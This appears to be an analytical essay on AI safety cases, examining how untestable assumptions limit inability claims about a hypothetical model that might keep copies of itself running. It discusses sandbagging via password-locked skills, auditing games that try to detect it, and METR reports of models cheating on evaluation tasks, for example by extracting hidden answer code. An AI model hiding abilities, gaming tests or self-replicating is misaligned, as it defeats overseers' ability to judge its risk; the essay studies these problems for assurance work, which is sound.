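Carmakers face a similar problem when they buy a part that was designed before the supplier knew which car it would go into. The road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262 calls such a part a "safety element out of context". A supplier designing a brake sensor, for example, has to guess what the car will be like, so it writes down its assumptions, such as that the power supply stays within a certain range and that another unit will detect if the sensor stops sending a signal. The carmaker then checks each of these assumptions of use against the actual car. If one is false, someone has to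 change the car or the sensor, or show that the difference doesn't matter.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) recommends that AI developers state the conditions under which a claim about a model holds and what customers must do to meet them, because the models become components of other people's systems. It discusses a safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that a model was not capable enough to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims of its own. That argument assumed a certain amount of human oversight. A customer who buys the model doesn't get the oversight with it, so the claim may not hold in the customer's company. The paper also recommends tying test results to an identified configuration of the model.

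For M, the developer could say that the claim assumes M starts with no more than $500 and has no access to anyone else's accounts. A customer who plans to connect M to her firm's cloud account can then see that the claim doesn't cover her. Stating these assumptions helps her because she knows what she is connecting M to. Stating the condition that the developer didn't train M to hide the skill helps her little, because she can't tell from what she knows about her own firm whether it is true.

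### Guarantees that hold because nothing happens

Computer scientists have a stricter version of the same idea, the assume–guarantee contract. A component's contract consists of an assumption A about its surroundings and a guarantee G about its own behavior, and the component meets the contract if G holds whenever A does. To combine two components, engineers check that each one's guarantee, together with what they know about the surroundings, satisfies the other's assumption. If the components rely on each other, the engineers must also check that the reasoning isn't circular.

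Suppose the Ariane unit had come with the contract "if the horizontal bias never exceeds 32,767, the unit keeps sending correct flight data". The unit would not have broken this contract on 4 June, because the assumption was false on that flight, so checking only whether the unit met its contract would have revealed nothing wrong. The mistake was putting the unit in a rocket that didn't satisfy the assumption.

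If a contract's assumption is never true, every component meets the contract, whatever the guarantee G is, because an "if" sentence with a false condition is automatically true. Engineers can easily miss this problem because the check succeeds.

Suppose an engineer is designing a circuit in which a processor requests data from a memory chip, and she wants every request to get a response eventually. She tests this with a model checker, a program that examines every possible run of a formal model of the design, and the check passes. But she forgot to connect the request signal, and the check passes only because no run contains a request.

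In 1997 Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM described a way to detect such vacuous passes. In their experience, about 20% of the properties they checked passed vacuously in the first runs on a new hardware design, and these passes always pointed to a real problem. Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi later extended the method to a more expressive language for stating properties. The basic idea is to replace part of the property with something that can't be true and then run the check again. The engineer's property is

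G(request → F response),

where G means "at every moment" and F means "now or at some later moment". She replaces "response" with "false". Since nothing can make "false" true, the new property holds only if no request ever occurs.

| Design | Every request gets a response | Every request leads to something impossible | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request signal connected | Holds | Fails | The first result is meaningful |
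| Request signal disconnected | Holds | Holds | The first result is vacuous |

When the second check fails, the model checker produces a run that contains a request. Because the original property holds, that run also contains a response, so the engineer can see an example of the design doing what she wanted.

An evaluator can do something similar with M. Suppose an engineer restarted a crashed copy in every one of the 20 attempts. Then the claim that no unaided attempt lasted 30 days is true only because there were no unaided attempts. To rule this out, the evaluator needs to identify attempts in which the condition held. She can check for outside help in the payment records and the engineers' logs. She can't check the condition about hiding the skill this way, because nothing in the logs shows whether M was trained to hide it. She also has no formal model of M and the market that would let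 her check every possible run.

### Removing doubts one at a time

Engineers also need a way to look for assumptions that nobody has written down. *Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) proposes building the whole argument around reasons for doubt. On their account, people are justified in believing a claim only to the extent that they have eliminated reasons to doubt it. They start with a claim, ask what could make it false or unsupported, and look for evidence against each of these possibilities, which they call defeaters. They sort defeaters into three kinds by what each one attacks. Their main example is a medical device keypad whose markings must not confuse users.

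| Kind of defeater | What it attacks | Example for the keypad | Example for M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | Users made errors because they misread a key | An unaided copy lasted 30 days |
| Undermining | The evidence | The experts reviewed an old version of the design | The logs come from an earlier version of M |
| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | The review process was deficient | M was failing on purpose |

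In the keypad example, the evidence is an expert review that found no ambiguous markings and logs that show no user errors. Goodenough and colleagues raise six specific doubts about this evidence. The review may have covered the wrong design or followed a poor process. The logs may be inaccurate, there may have been too few trials, and the users or the conditions may have been unusual. They treat the first four doubts as eliminated and describe their confidence as "4 out of 6", which isn't a fraction or a probability. They care mostly about the two remaining doubts, because someone can decide whether these are worth more work.

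Goodenough and colleagues hold that a successful test matters only because of the doubts it removes. More attempts by M would not remove the doubt about whether it was failing on purpose, and they would not make Hempel's proviso less doubtful either. The proviso amounts to assuming that there are no undercutting defeaters of this sort.

That assumption is open-ended, and Goodenough and colleagues state it explicitly in the argument. One of their undercutting defeaters for the keypad is that the engineers may have missed a relevant design error. They concede that people can always think of further doubts, and in practice stop when none seems credible. Earman and colleagues would presumably object that nobody can test whether the list of doubts is complete. But an engineer can at least test whether it is badly incomplete, by giving the keypad to people who haven't seen her list and asking them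 to find faults.

### Leaving no credible doubt standing

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set a more demanding standard in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which makes a systematic search for defeaters part of the method. They want confidence in a safety case to be "indefeasible". In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (2024), Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby explain that this means being confident that the claim is true and that no overlooked or unresolved doubt could change that judgement.

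Someone may attach a vague doubt, such as "I think there's something missing here", to a point in the argument. The team either dismisses the doubt or sharpens it into a specific defeater and builds a small argument for or against that defeater. If the defeater turns out to be false, the original case stands, and the team can keep the exchange as a comment for later readers. If it turns out to be true, the team must change the case and perhaps the system, unless it judges the flaw insignificant enough to accept as a residual risk.

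The software that supports the method treats a claim as unsupported until the team has dealt with any doubt about it. Normally, it does the same to every claim that depends on that one, up to the top-level claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies this rule to AI, so a case is incomplete until its authors have either dismissed each potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt.

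To judge whether evidence supports a claim, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend measures such as the logarithm of the ratio in Bayes's rule,

log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)],

where E is the evidence and C the claim. They treat a claim with a value near zero as unsupported.

For an untestable condition, this measure is zero for every available observation, so no evidence could ever support the condition under their rules. The author can still designate it as an assumption, which the software then counts as true. Bloomfield and colleagues require a justification, but the software doesn't check whether it is any good. An author who can't show that the developer didn't train M to hide its skill could therefore complete the case in the software by calling that claim an assumption. She could not honestly accept the doubt as a residual risk instead, because a hidden ability to keep copies running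 is too significant to qualify.

### The people who want the system to pass

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias. Someone who sets out to show that a system is safe tends to notice evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She thinks engineers should instead look for ways the system could be unsafe.

Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the Nimrod accident supports her. Fourteen people died when the aircraft caught fire. According to Haddon-Cave, the people responsible for its safety case assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because the type had been flying for 30 years. He also found that the contractor had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", and had not told its customer how many there were.

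Defenders of safety cases reply that the method can include the attack Leveson wants. Bloomfield and colleagues agree that human judgement is prone to confirmation bias and call vigorous, skeptical debate the best defence. They tell developers to deliberately raise doubts about their own case. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) adds counterclaims and counter-cases, in which someone argues for the opposite of what the developer wants to show. Clymer and colleagues' 2024 paper on AI safety cases similarly suggests that regulators review a "risk case" alongside each safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that industry authorities, including the UK Ministry of Defence, have considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases.

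The replies show that a safety case need not be one-sided, but not that defeaters make people less biased. The same developer can choose which doubts to raise and then decide that they have been answered. An outsider with a reason to find faults seems a better safeguard, if she can see enough of the system to find them.

Language models might also help to find doubts. In an informal trial described in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, Bloomfield (2025) gave ChatGPT and Gemini Pro a report on an engineering project and asked each for defeaters. Their lists contained many of the same core risks. He then estimated the total number of defeaters using a method that biologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake. If one list has n₁ items, the other has n₂, and m items appear on both, the estimated total is n₁n₂/m. Two lists of 30 with 20 items in common would suggest 45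 defeaters, of which the lists together contain 40.

From two lists of about 40 items, the method estimated a total of about 70. Bloomfield calls this figure speculative. It is probably too low, because the method assumes that the lists are independent, and he points out that models trained on similar data may not produce independent lists. If they don't, the models are likely to miss the same things, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. Neither model found the specific defeater he considered most important, though they found its general class.

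### Doubts that stay open

A list of doubts is useful to a later reviewer only if she can tell what each one means and what people did about it. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and drew up 16 criteria for documenting these doubts, known as defeaters. They turned the criteria into a card that records what the doubt is, why it matters, who was involved, when and where it arises, and how people are dealing with it. The card also records whether the doubt is still open, what assumptions it depends on, what event would trigger it, and what risk would remain after any remedy.

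One of their examples is a drone that has to detect other aircraft while flying out of its operator's sight. Its safety case assumed that combining several sensors makes detection more reliable. But in some conditions the sensors disagree, and the drone alternates between avoiding an object and ignoring it. The card records that this happened in 15 of 100 test missions, typically in glare or partial cloud. It lists a proposed change to how the drone points its camera, but the change isn't possible on every airframe, and the defeater remains open.

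Writing the card requires people to be specific about their doubts as well as their claims. Gohar and colleagues found that several defeaters in the literature amount to little more than "Unless it doesn't work". Nobody can investigate or rule out such a doubt, so it is as empty as the claim that M can't do the task provided nothing enables it to. With a defeater like "Unless M recognises the simulated market from its unusually round prices", the testers at least know what to change.

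Gohar and colleagues tried the cards on two main examples and left studies with real users for later. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a developer leaves out serious doubts or fills the case with minor ones to make it look well tested. For example, a developer could report eliminating 48 of 50 doubts about M, which would sound impressive, but the remaining two might be that M was failing on purpose and that the simulated market was unrealistic.

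Barrett and colleagues published a table of 18 defeaters for the draft safety case of a fictional robotics company, listing the part of the argument each one attacks, its status and its severity. One is marked "superseded", and the other 17 remain unresolved in some way. Some entries also record whether and how the doubt could be resolved. One is a gap in a definition that the authors could fix, and another is a serious doubt that more evidence or better arguments could not solve. This comes close to separating untested conditions from untestable ones, which a count of open doubts would not do.

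Barrett and colleagues say that an open defeater shows where the case needs more work and doesn't mean the case will fail. That seems right for a draft, and so they changed the fictional company's decision from whether to deploy the AI to whether to keep investing in the safety case and its controls. The Nimrod contractor also left many items open, but its customer accepted the work without knowing how many.

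### Watching for an assumption to fail

An assumption that is true when engineers write the safety case can become false later. Companies that follow UL 4600, an American safety standard for driverless vehicles and similar products, define safety performance indicators and monitor them in service. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who did much of the drafting, explains that each indicator combines a measurement with a threshold and belongs to a particular claim in the case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt.

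Suppose the safety case for a driverless car assumes that the car will fail to notice a pedestrian within half a second at most once in 1,000 encounters. After six months, the company finds from its logs that this happens three times in 1,000. The car may not have hit anyone, but the company now knows that its argument depends on a false assumption. If it had counted only collisions, it might not have found out until someone was injured.

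Some of the conditions behind the claim about M would be easy to monitor in this way. If the testers found that M fails at rents from $5 to $20 a day, the developer can check prices every week and repeat the tests when the rent falls below $5. It can also set an expiry date for the claim, as Barrett and colleagues do for their fictional company. Their main claim covers three months, and a new version of the underlying model must go through validation again before it may add code to the company's products.

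It is much harder to find an indicator for the condition that the developer didn't train M to hide the skill. The developer could watch for M succeeding in service at tasks it failed in tests, which would reveal a model that hid the skill inconsistently. But if the skill appears only after someone enters a long password, the first sign may be a copy of M already running on computers nobody is watching. Until someone enters the password, the indicator would raise no alarm whether or not M had the skill, so a year without an alarm would give a regulator no additional reason to believe that the condition holds.

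## How doubt about a condition limits confidence in a claim

Suppose M's developer pays for 3,000 attempts in the simulated market, and no copy lasts 30 days. A regulator who reads the logs still has some doubt about whether the developer trained M to hide the skill. The 3,000 failures do very little to make up for that doubt.

### Three thousand attempts

The 14% limit from M's first 20 failures was the success rate p at which (1 − p)²⁰ falls to 5%. For n independent attempts and small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, which falls to 5% when np is about 3. So after n attempts without a success, we can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 3,000 attempts, the rule gives a limit of 0.1%.

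Now let A be the condition that the developer did not train M to hide the skill. Let y be the probability that an attempt succeeds if A holds, and x the probability that A fails. Then

P(success) = (1 − x) · y + x · P(success | A fails).

The 3,000 attempts tell the regulator nothing about the last factor, because a model trained to fail would have failed them all. If she knows nothing else about that case, she can say only that the factor is at most 1. Therefore

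P(success) ≤ (1 − x) · y + x = x + y − xy.

If y is 0.001 and she puts x at 0.05 after seeing the test results, the bound is 0.05095, nearly all of which comes from x. Ten times as many attempts would reduce y to 0.0001, but the bound would fall only to about 0.0501, and no number of attempts could bring it below 0.05.

### The reactor software

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues derived the same bound for a different purpose in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). In the early 1990s, British experts had to assess the software that would shut down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency. The original requirement was that it fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but the experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that a limit of one in 1,000 was enough, partly because the plant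 also had a simpler hardware system, and the regulators accepted that figure.

At one stage, people seemed to reason that if they were fairly confident of a failure probability of one in 10,000, they could claim one in 1,000 and treat it as certain. Bishop and colleagues asked when this is justified. Suppose an expert will state only that she has confidence 1 − x that the failure probability is below y. The most pessimistic beliefs consistent with this put the failure probability at y if she is right and at 1 if she is wrong, so the overall failure probability is x + y − xy. To justify a claim of one in 1,000, she needs to be 99.91% confident that the failure probability is below one in 10,000. This kind of worst-case calculation later became known as conservative Bayesian inference.

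Their x covers every reason for doubting that the failure probability is below y, including bad luck in the tests, whereas the regulator's x covers only doubt about the condition. Her 95% confidence in the 0.1% figure also leaves some room for bad luck. But she needn't add another 5% to x, because x is the weight given to a worst case in which M always succeeds, and the 3,000 failures rule that out if A holds. If she began by treating all values of p as equally likely, she would now put the chance of success on the next attempt, given A, at about one in 3,000, so 0.001 is already a cautious value for y.

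Bishop and colleagues also warn against using the bound for one demand to calculate the risk over many. If users make 100 attempts with M, treating each as an independent 5.1% risk gives a 99.5% chance of at least one success. But A either holds for all 100 attempts or fails for all 100. In the worst case, there is a 5% chance that A fails and every attempt succeeds, and a 95% chance that A holds and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. The chance of at least one success is then about 14%.

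### Why a clean record helps reactor software more than M

For ordinary software, a record without failures greatly lowers the upper bound on the failure probability. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, an expert is 99% confident that the failure probability is below 0.0005. The bound is about 0.0105 before any testing and 0.000573 after 50 demands without a failure, because software that was likely to fail would probably have done so by then. Similarly, *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that if someone is 95% confident that a system has no critical faults, and it then runs for n hours without failing, they can expect about 10n more hours without failure.

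These results assume that the test demands represent real use and that the testers recognise every failure. If M is failing on purpose, its test attempts do not represent what it would do for someone who knew how to unlock the skill. Raising the number of attempts from 50 to 50,000 would not help, because M would fail those too.

Clean results can even increase the doubt about A. Suppose that before any tests the regulator gave A a 5% chance of failing, and thought that if A held, M was as likely to have the skill as not. A model that had the skill and used it would almost certainly have succeeded at least once in 3,000 attempts. Once she has ruled that out, M either lacks the skill or hides it, and the probability that it hides it is

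0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 0.095,

or nearly twice what it was.

### Testing the condition instead

Suppose an auditor searches a sample of M's training records. If the developer trained M to hide the skill, the search finds signs of this 60% of the time. If not, it raises a false alarm 5% of the time. The search comes back clean, which had a 40% chance of happening if A fails and a 95% chance if A holds. Starting again from a doubt of 5%, Bayes's rule gives a new doubt of

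0.05 × 0.40 / (0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 0.022,

and the bound falls to about 0.023. This rather mediocre check has more than halved the bound, whereas another 27,000 attempts would have lowered it by less than 2%. (An alarm would have raised the doubt to about 39%.) A second clean check would reduce the doubt to about 0.9%, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Searching the same sample again would probably miss the same things.

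The auditor could also ask the developer to sign a statement that it did no such training. If honest and dishonest developers are both 99% likely to sign, a signature leaves the doubt unchanged at 5%, because the 99% cancels out of Bayes's rule. If penalties for lying reduced the dishonest developer's chance of signing to 80%, a signature would lower the doubt to about 4.1%.

A is untestable for someone only if every check she could carry out is like the first signature, so that any result multiplies the odds on A by 1. One useless check doesn't make A untestable, since there may be better ones. A regulator who can only send instructions to a model with a password-locked skill is practically in this position. With access to the training records, she could run the auditor's search, and a clean result would multiply the odds on A by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4.

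The ratio can also be so close to 1 that it makes little difference. If the search found hidden training only 6% of the time, with the same 5% rate of false alarms, a clean result would reduce the doubt from 5% to 4.95%. A is then testable, but a regulator with a deadline might as well treat it as untestable. She also needs to know the detection rate. For sandbagging, measuring it means trying the check on models deliberately trained to hide a skill.

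### Numbers without a basis

The 60% could come from an experiment, but the initial 5% had no particular source. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, made this complaint about a whole field. They reviewed twelve proposals for calculating how much confidence a safety argument deserves, and found that nine gave implausible results in some cases. With one technique, reducing confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered the calculated confidence in the system's safety only from 90% to 86%. Under another, an argument about 21 hazards was acceptable even though the evidence about one of them was strongly unfavourable.

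The bound avoids this fault, because anyone who put the doubt about A at 99.9% would get a bound of nearly 100%, however good the other evidence was. But Graydon and Holloway also found that none of the proposals had a trustworthy source for its input figures, and they warned that numbers can lead readers to trust an assessment too much. Both points apply to x. According to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), such a method can be only as conservative as the assessor's beliefs and observations allow. If the regulator's 5% should have been 30%, a bound of 5.1% is too low to be conservative.

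Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) reply in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* that they calculate confidence only after checking the argument's logic and dealing with its defeaters, so they would already have rejected a list of hazards that nobody believed was complete. This answers the counterexamples fairly well but not the complaint about sources, since experts still have to estimate how likely each assumption is to be true.

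*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* suggests using language models instead of experts in a version of the Delphi method, a structured way of collecting and combining estimates. This could make the estimates easier to reproduce, but it wouldn't necessarily make them accurate. Graydon and Holloway had already pointed out that a technique that always reports medium confidence is perfectly repeatable. The paper also found that for a seven-part fragment of a cyber inability case, assessors would need about 99.3% confidence in each part to have 95% confidence in the whole fragment. It predicted that this would be very hard to achieve.

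The better defence of the bound is that people can use it without believing any particular value of x. The table gives the bound for four values of x, first with more attempts and then with the auditor's clean search.

| Doubt about A before the search | 3,000 attempts | 30,000 attempts | 3,000 attempts and one clean search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20.1% | 20.0% | 9.6% |
| 5% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 2.3% |
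| 1% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.20% | 0.11% | 0.14% |

Two people who disagree about whether x is 1% or 20% can still agree that a clean search would raise confidence in the claim more than another 27,000 attempts would. The attempts would raise it more only if x were below about 0.16%.

Few people could honestly claim to be that sure. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) makes a similar calculation for scientific reports on possible catastrophes. Suppose a report puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. The paper cites an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much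 scrutiny as the leading ones. This suggests that people should rarely be 99.9% sure that an argument has no serious flaw, though it isn't direct evidence of how often developers secretly train models to fail.

Ord and colleagues also explain why the correction matters mainly for very small risks. If M succeeded in 10% of attempts when A held, a 5% doubt about A would raise the bound only to 14.5%, and the regulator would already be worried by the 10%. If M succeeded in only 0.1% of attempts, the same doubt would make the bound about 50 times the test figure.

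### When nobody can defend a value for x

*How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) recommends that companies and regulators study how often past safety claims turned out to be wrong, and how badly. Aviation has a long record of accidents and near misses, but AI safety cases are only a few years old, and a developer that successfully trained a model to hide a skill wouldn't appear in a record of wrong claims.

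*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that people who can't avoid a choice have to work with imprecise and contested probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. That is true, but the regulator can make the choice without settling on a figure for x. She can decide what risk t she would accept and work backwards:

x ≤ (t − y) / (1 − y).

If she would accept a 1% chance of success per attempt, and y is 0.1%, then x can be at most about 0.9%, so she would need to be at least about 99.1% confident in the developer. She may not know whether her confidence is 80% or 95%, but she can still know that it is below 99.1%.

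If several reviewers each defend a different figure, the regulator can use the highest. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) takes a similar approach to uncertain records: assessors who don't know which kinds of failure occurred calculate their confidence for each possibility and use the lowest. But if nobody can rule out any value of x, the highest is 100%. The bound is then also 100%, so although the regulator knows how M behaves if A holds, she has no useful limit on the risk if A is false.

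She can still try to limit how bad that other case would be. Suppose she has reason to think that even if A fails, an attempt succeeds with a probability of at most q. The bound becomes

(1 − x) · y + x · q.

In an example from Bishop and colleagues' 2024 paper, engineers are 99% confident that an aircraft has at most a one in a billion chance of a catastrophic failure on each flight, and certain that the chance is no worse than one in 1,000. The chance of a catastrophic failure on each flight is then at most about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times worse than the original claim but much better than the 1% bound they would have without the second limit. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, calls such second limits "backup claims". He notes that regulators like to see such evidence even though it would be superfluous if the main claim were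 certain.

In M's case, the companies that rent out computers might check customers' identities so well that even a model with the skill would get past them at most one time in ten. Then q is 0.1, and with x at 5% the bound falls from 5.1% to about 0.6%. Even if nobody can defend any value of x, the bound is at most 10%, because a weighted average of 0.1% and 10% can't be more than 10%. But the one-in-ten figure must come from tests with people or models known to be good at evading such checks. A figure based on watching M try and fail would also depend on A.

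## Whether developer intent can be checked independently of the test result

A regulator can't tell from M's failures whether the developer trained M to hide the skill, so she needs separate evidence of the developer's intent. That evidence can come from the company's records, from its employees and from outsiders' analysis of its products. How much it helps depends on what she means by intent.

### Intended use, intended solution, hidden aim

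Some safety claims cover only the use that the developer intended. M's developer might sell it for answering customers' emails, with a safety case that covers nothing else. That intent is easy to check, because the developer fixes the intended use by publishing it. A regulator also needs to know what people really do with M, and would have to check that in records of use. In November 2025, for example, OpenAI assured METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that it was not relying on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for critical safety or evaluation functions inside the company. An outsider with the company's access logs could find out whether that was true.

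People also use intent to decide whether a result counts as a success. If M is supposed to pay its rent and instead edits the simulated landlord's accounts, the copy survives, but not in the way the testers intended. The relevant intent here is that of whoever wrote the task, who may not work for the developer.

Developer intent is hard to check when the developer trained an aim into the model and did not disclose it. M's hiding condition is about such aims. The intended use is in the terms of sale and the intended solution is in the task instructions, but a developer with a hidden aim has a reason not to write it anywhere a regulator will look.

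### Eleven hours or 270

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. In June, METR (2026) reported three very different time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, based on the same attempts. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. METR defines cheating as getting a better result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

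| How METR scores a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (it discards the attempt) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats successfully on four and fails the other three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the testers discard the four cheating attempts. When METR discarded cheating attempts in its own evaluation, it had no data left for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR does not consider the result of any of these three scoring methods a robust measurement of what the model it tested can do.

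METR had faced the same choice seven months earlier, when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 attempts as possible cheating, and human reviewers decided that 14 of them were. Scoring those 14 as failures gave a time horizon of about two hours and 40 minutes, and scoring them as successes gave about three hours and 50 minutes, but METR's conclusions would have been the same either way.

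A second reviewer with the transcripts could rescore every attempt without guessing at a hidden motive, because METR's definition and the task instructions are in writing. Rescoring would take some judgement, since METR's reviewers rejected nearly half of what the monitor flagged, but Lange would say that this is how a shared practice works. Earman and Roberts could also accept this, because METR published a separate figure for each scoring rule, so readers know what each figure means.

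However, METR thinks that the wording of the instructions and the prompts in the test software can influence how often the model cheats. Misunderstanding probably doesn't fully explain the cheating, since METR's *Progress Report* (2025) concluded from earlier cases that AI systems know users don't want such behavior and do it anyway.

The task author's intent may be the wrong standard for an inability claim. Suppose M keeps a copy running by exploiting a bug in the simulated billing system. METR's usual rule would count this as a failure. But if real billing systems have the same bug, M could exploit it after release, so a regulator should count the attempt as a success. If only the simulation has the bug, she can ignore the attempt. She can check whether the exploit would work outside the test by examining real billing systems, without knowing what the testers intended.

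### Five models and a team of auditors

To test whether auditors can detect hidden training, someone who knows how the models were trained has to keep that history from them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes such an exercise, led by the UK AI Security Institute. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of the same size had to say which ones were deliberately underperforming, and on which tests. The idea came from an earlier blinded audit by Marks and colleagues (2025). Unlike in earlier games, the red team could also prepare honest models that an overly suspicious auditor would wrongly flag.

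The red team had trained two of the five models to sandbag, which meant doing worse on at least one test unless the input contained a password. With the password, a sandbagger had to score at least ten percentage points higher, which showed that it still had the skill. The other three models had kept their abilities, although the red team was allowed to give them odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages.

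The blue team had 160 person-hours for the first phase. It could read the models' answers, try different prompts and compare the models with a weaker one it knew was honest. It could also use simple classifiers, called probes, to look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It judged one of the five models correctly, catching one sandbagger but missing the other and accusing all three honest models.

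The team flagged half of the sandbaggers and all of the honest models. If these results were typical, a flag from this team would be evidence against sandbagging, and by Bayes's rule it would halve the odds that a model was sandbagging. Five models are far too few to establish such a rate, and Taylor and colleagues say they can't estimate one.

In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It could use up to 16 correct answers that a stronger model had given to the test's own questions. This worked much better on the sandbaggers. Training on a single correct answer was enough to bring out their full performance, and the team found the sandbagger it had missed. But the same training sometimes improved honest models too, and the team still classified only two of the five correctly.

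So the method was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Removal may be enough for a safety case. If evaluators train M on a correct demonstration and M still can't keep a copy running, the developer's intent matters less, because the training would probably have removed any sandbagging. If M improves, evaluators may not know whether it was hiding the skill or learned it during training, but they know M can easily do better than its original score.

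It is less clear that this would work for M. A correct demonstration would be a record of a model keeping a copy of itself running for 30 days, and perhaps nobody has one. A developer testing its most capable model can't get one from a stronger model either. Training a model on other tasks did not bring out its hidden ability on the task where it was underperforming. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that decide for themselves to underperform. Their tests had clear right answers, unlike a task such as keeping a business account open for a month.

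### What the developer meant and what the training did

A model can have a hidden ability without anyone intending it. Taylor and colleagues point out that a developer might try to delete a dangerous ability but use a method that only suppresses it. The developer could then truthfully say it never meant to mislead anyone, yet the model's test failures would be just as misleading as if the developer had intended them to be.

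This suggests that the condition in M's safety case would be better worded as "No training suppressed the skill without removing it" than as "Its developer did not train it to hide the skill", which seems to be about motive. The inference from "M failed" to "M can't do it" doesn't depend on motive, and the new wording covers accidents as well as fraud. It is also easier to test, because training M on a demonstration gives direct evidence about this condition, whatever anyone at the company intended. Motive still matters to a court deciding on a penalty and to a regulator deciding how far to trust the developer's other statements.

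### The diesel cars

Regulators have faced this problem with diesel cars, which are much simpler than language models. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche installed software in certain diesel cars that detected emissions tests and turned on the full emissions controls only during those tests. The cars met the standard in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxide in normal driving.

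When regulators tested only in the laboratory, a rigged car was about as likely to pass as a compliant one. In 2014, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*, researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, studied the cars' emissions in use and found higher emissions in both older models and newer ones with different emission controls.

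The road measurements did not prove intent, because a car may emit more than it did in the laboratory if the road is steep or a part is faulty. But a car with software to cheat the test was much more likely than one without it to do so badly on the road, so the condition that the cars had no such software was now testable. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) demanded an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that the cars had a second calibration, meant to run only during certification tests. The EPA issued its notice of violation on 18 September. According to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, the notice covered four-cylinder diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2015.

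The second calibration is the kind of independent explanation that Pietroski and Rey require, because someone can find it in the software without measuring any exhaust. It also explains why the exhaust was clean in the laboratory and dirty on the road. It is good evidence of intent, since instructions that run only during tests are hard to install by accident.

M may be a harder case than the cars. Volkswagen's software weakened the emissions controls in all normal driving, so anyone who measured the exhaust on an ordinary trip had a chance of catching it. A password-locked skill would stay hidden in ordinary use as well as in tests. A new setting makes a condition testable only if the hidden behavior is likely to appear there. For M, it may be more useful to change the model by training it on a demonstration, or to make the developer explain itself, as the agencies did next.

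### What METR asks developers to confirm

METR began asking formally in 2025, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5. In its progress report for that summer, METR wrote that OpenAI's answers to a new "assurance checklist" had made it more confident that the measured capabilities and monitoring results were not misleading. Readers of the public report couldn't see exactly what OpenAI had confirmed. In a comment on LessWrong, Lucas Sato wrote that "we" had redacted details and specific language about the checklist, but that no redaction had affected the conclusions.

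METR published a fuller summary in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The table gives five of OpenAI's assurances in shortened form, with some ways an outsider could check each one.

| What OpenAI told METR | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|
| Nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities | Search the training records, or train the model on correct demonstrations |
| No direct training pressure pushed the model to hide misaligned reasoning in its reasoning traces | Inspect the rewards used in training |
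| OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's core results | Read internal test results and interview staff |
| OpenAI had shared any technique or tool known to improve performance drastically | Interview the people who use the model most |
| The model could not access or perform security-critical functions without some human oversight | Examine its permissions and access logs |

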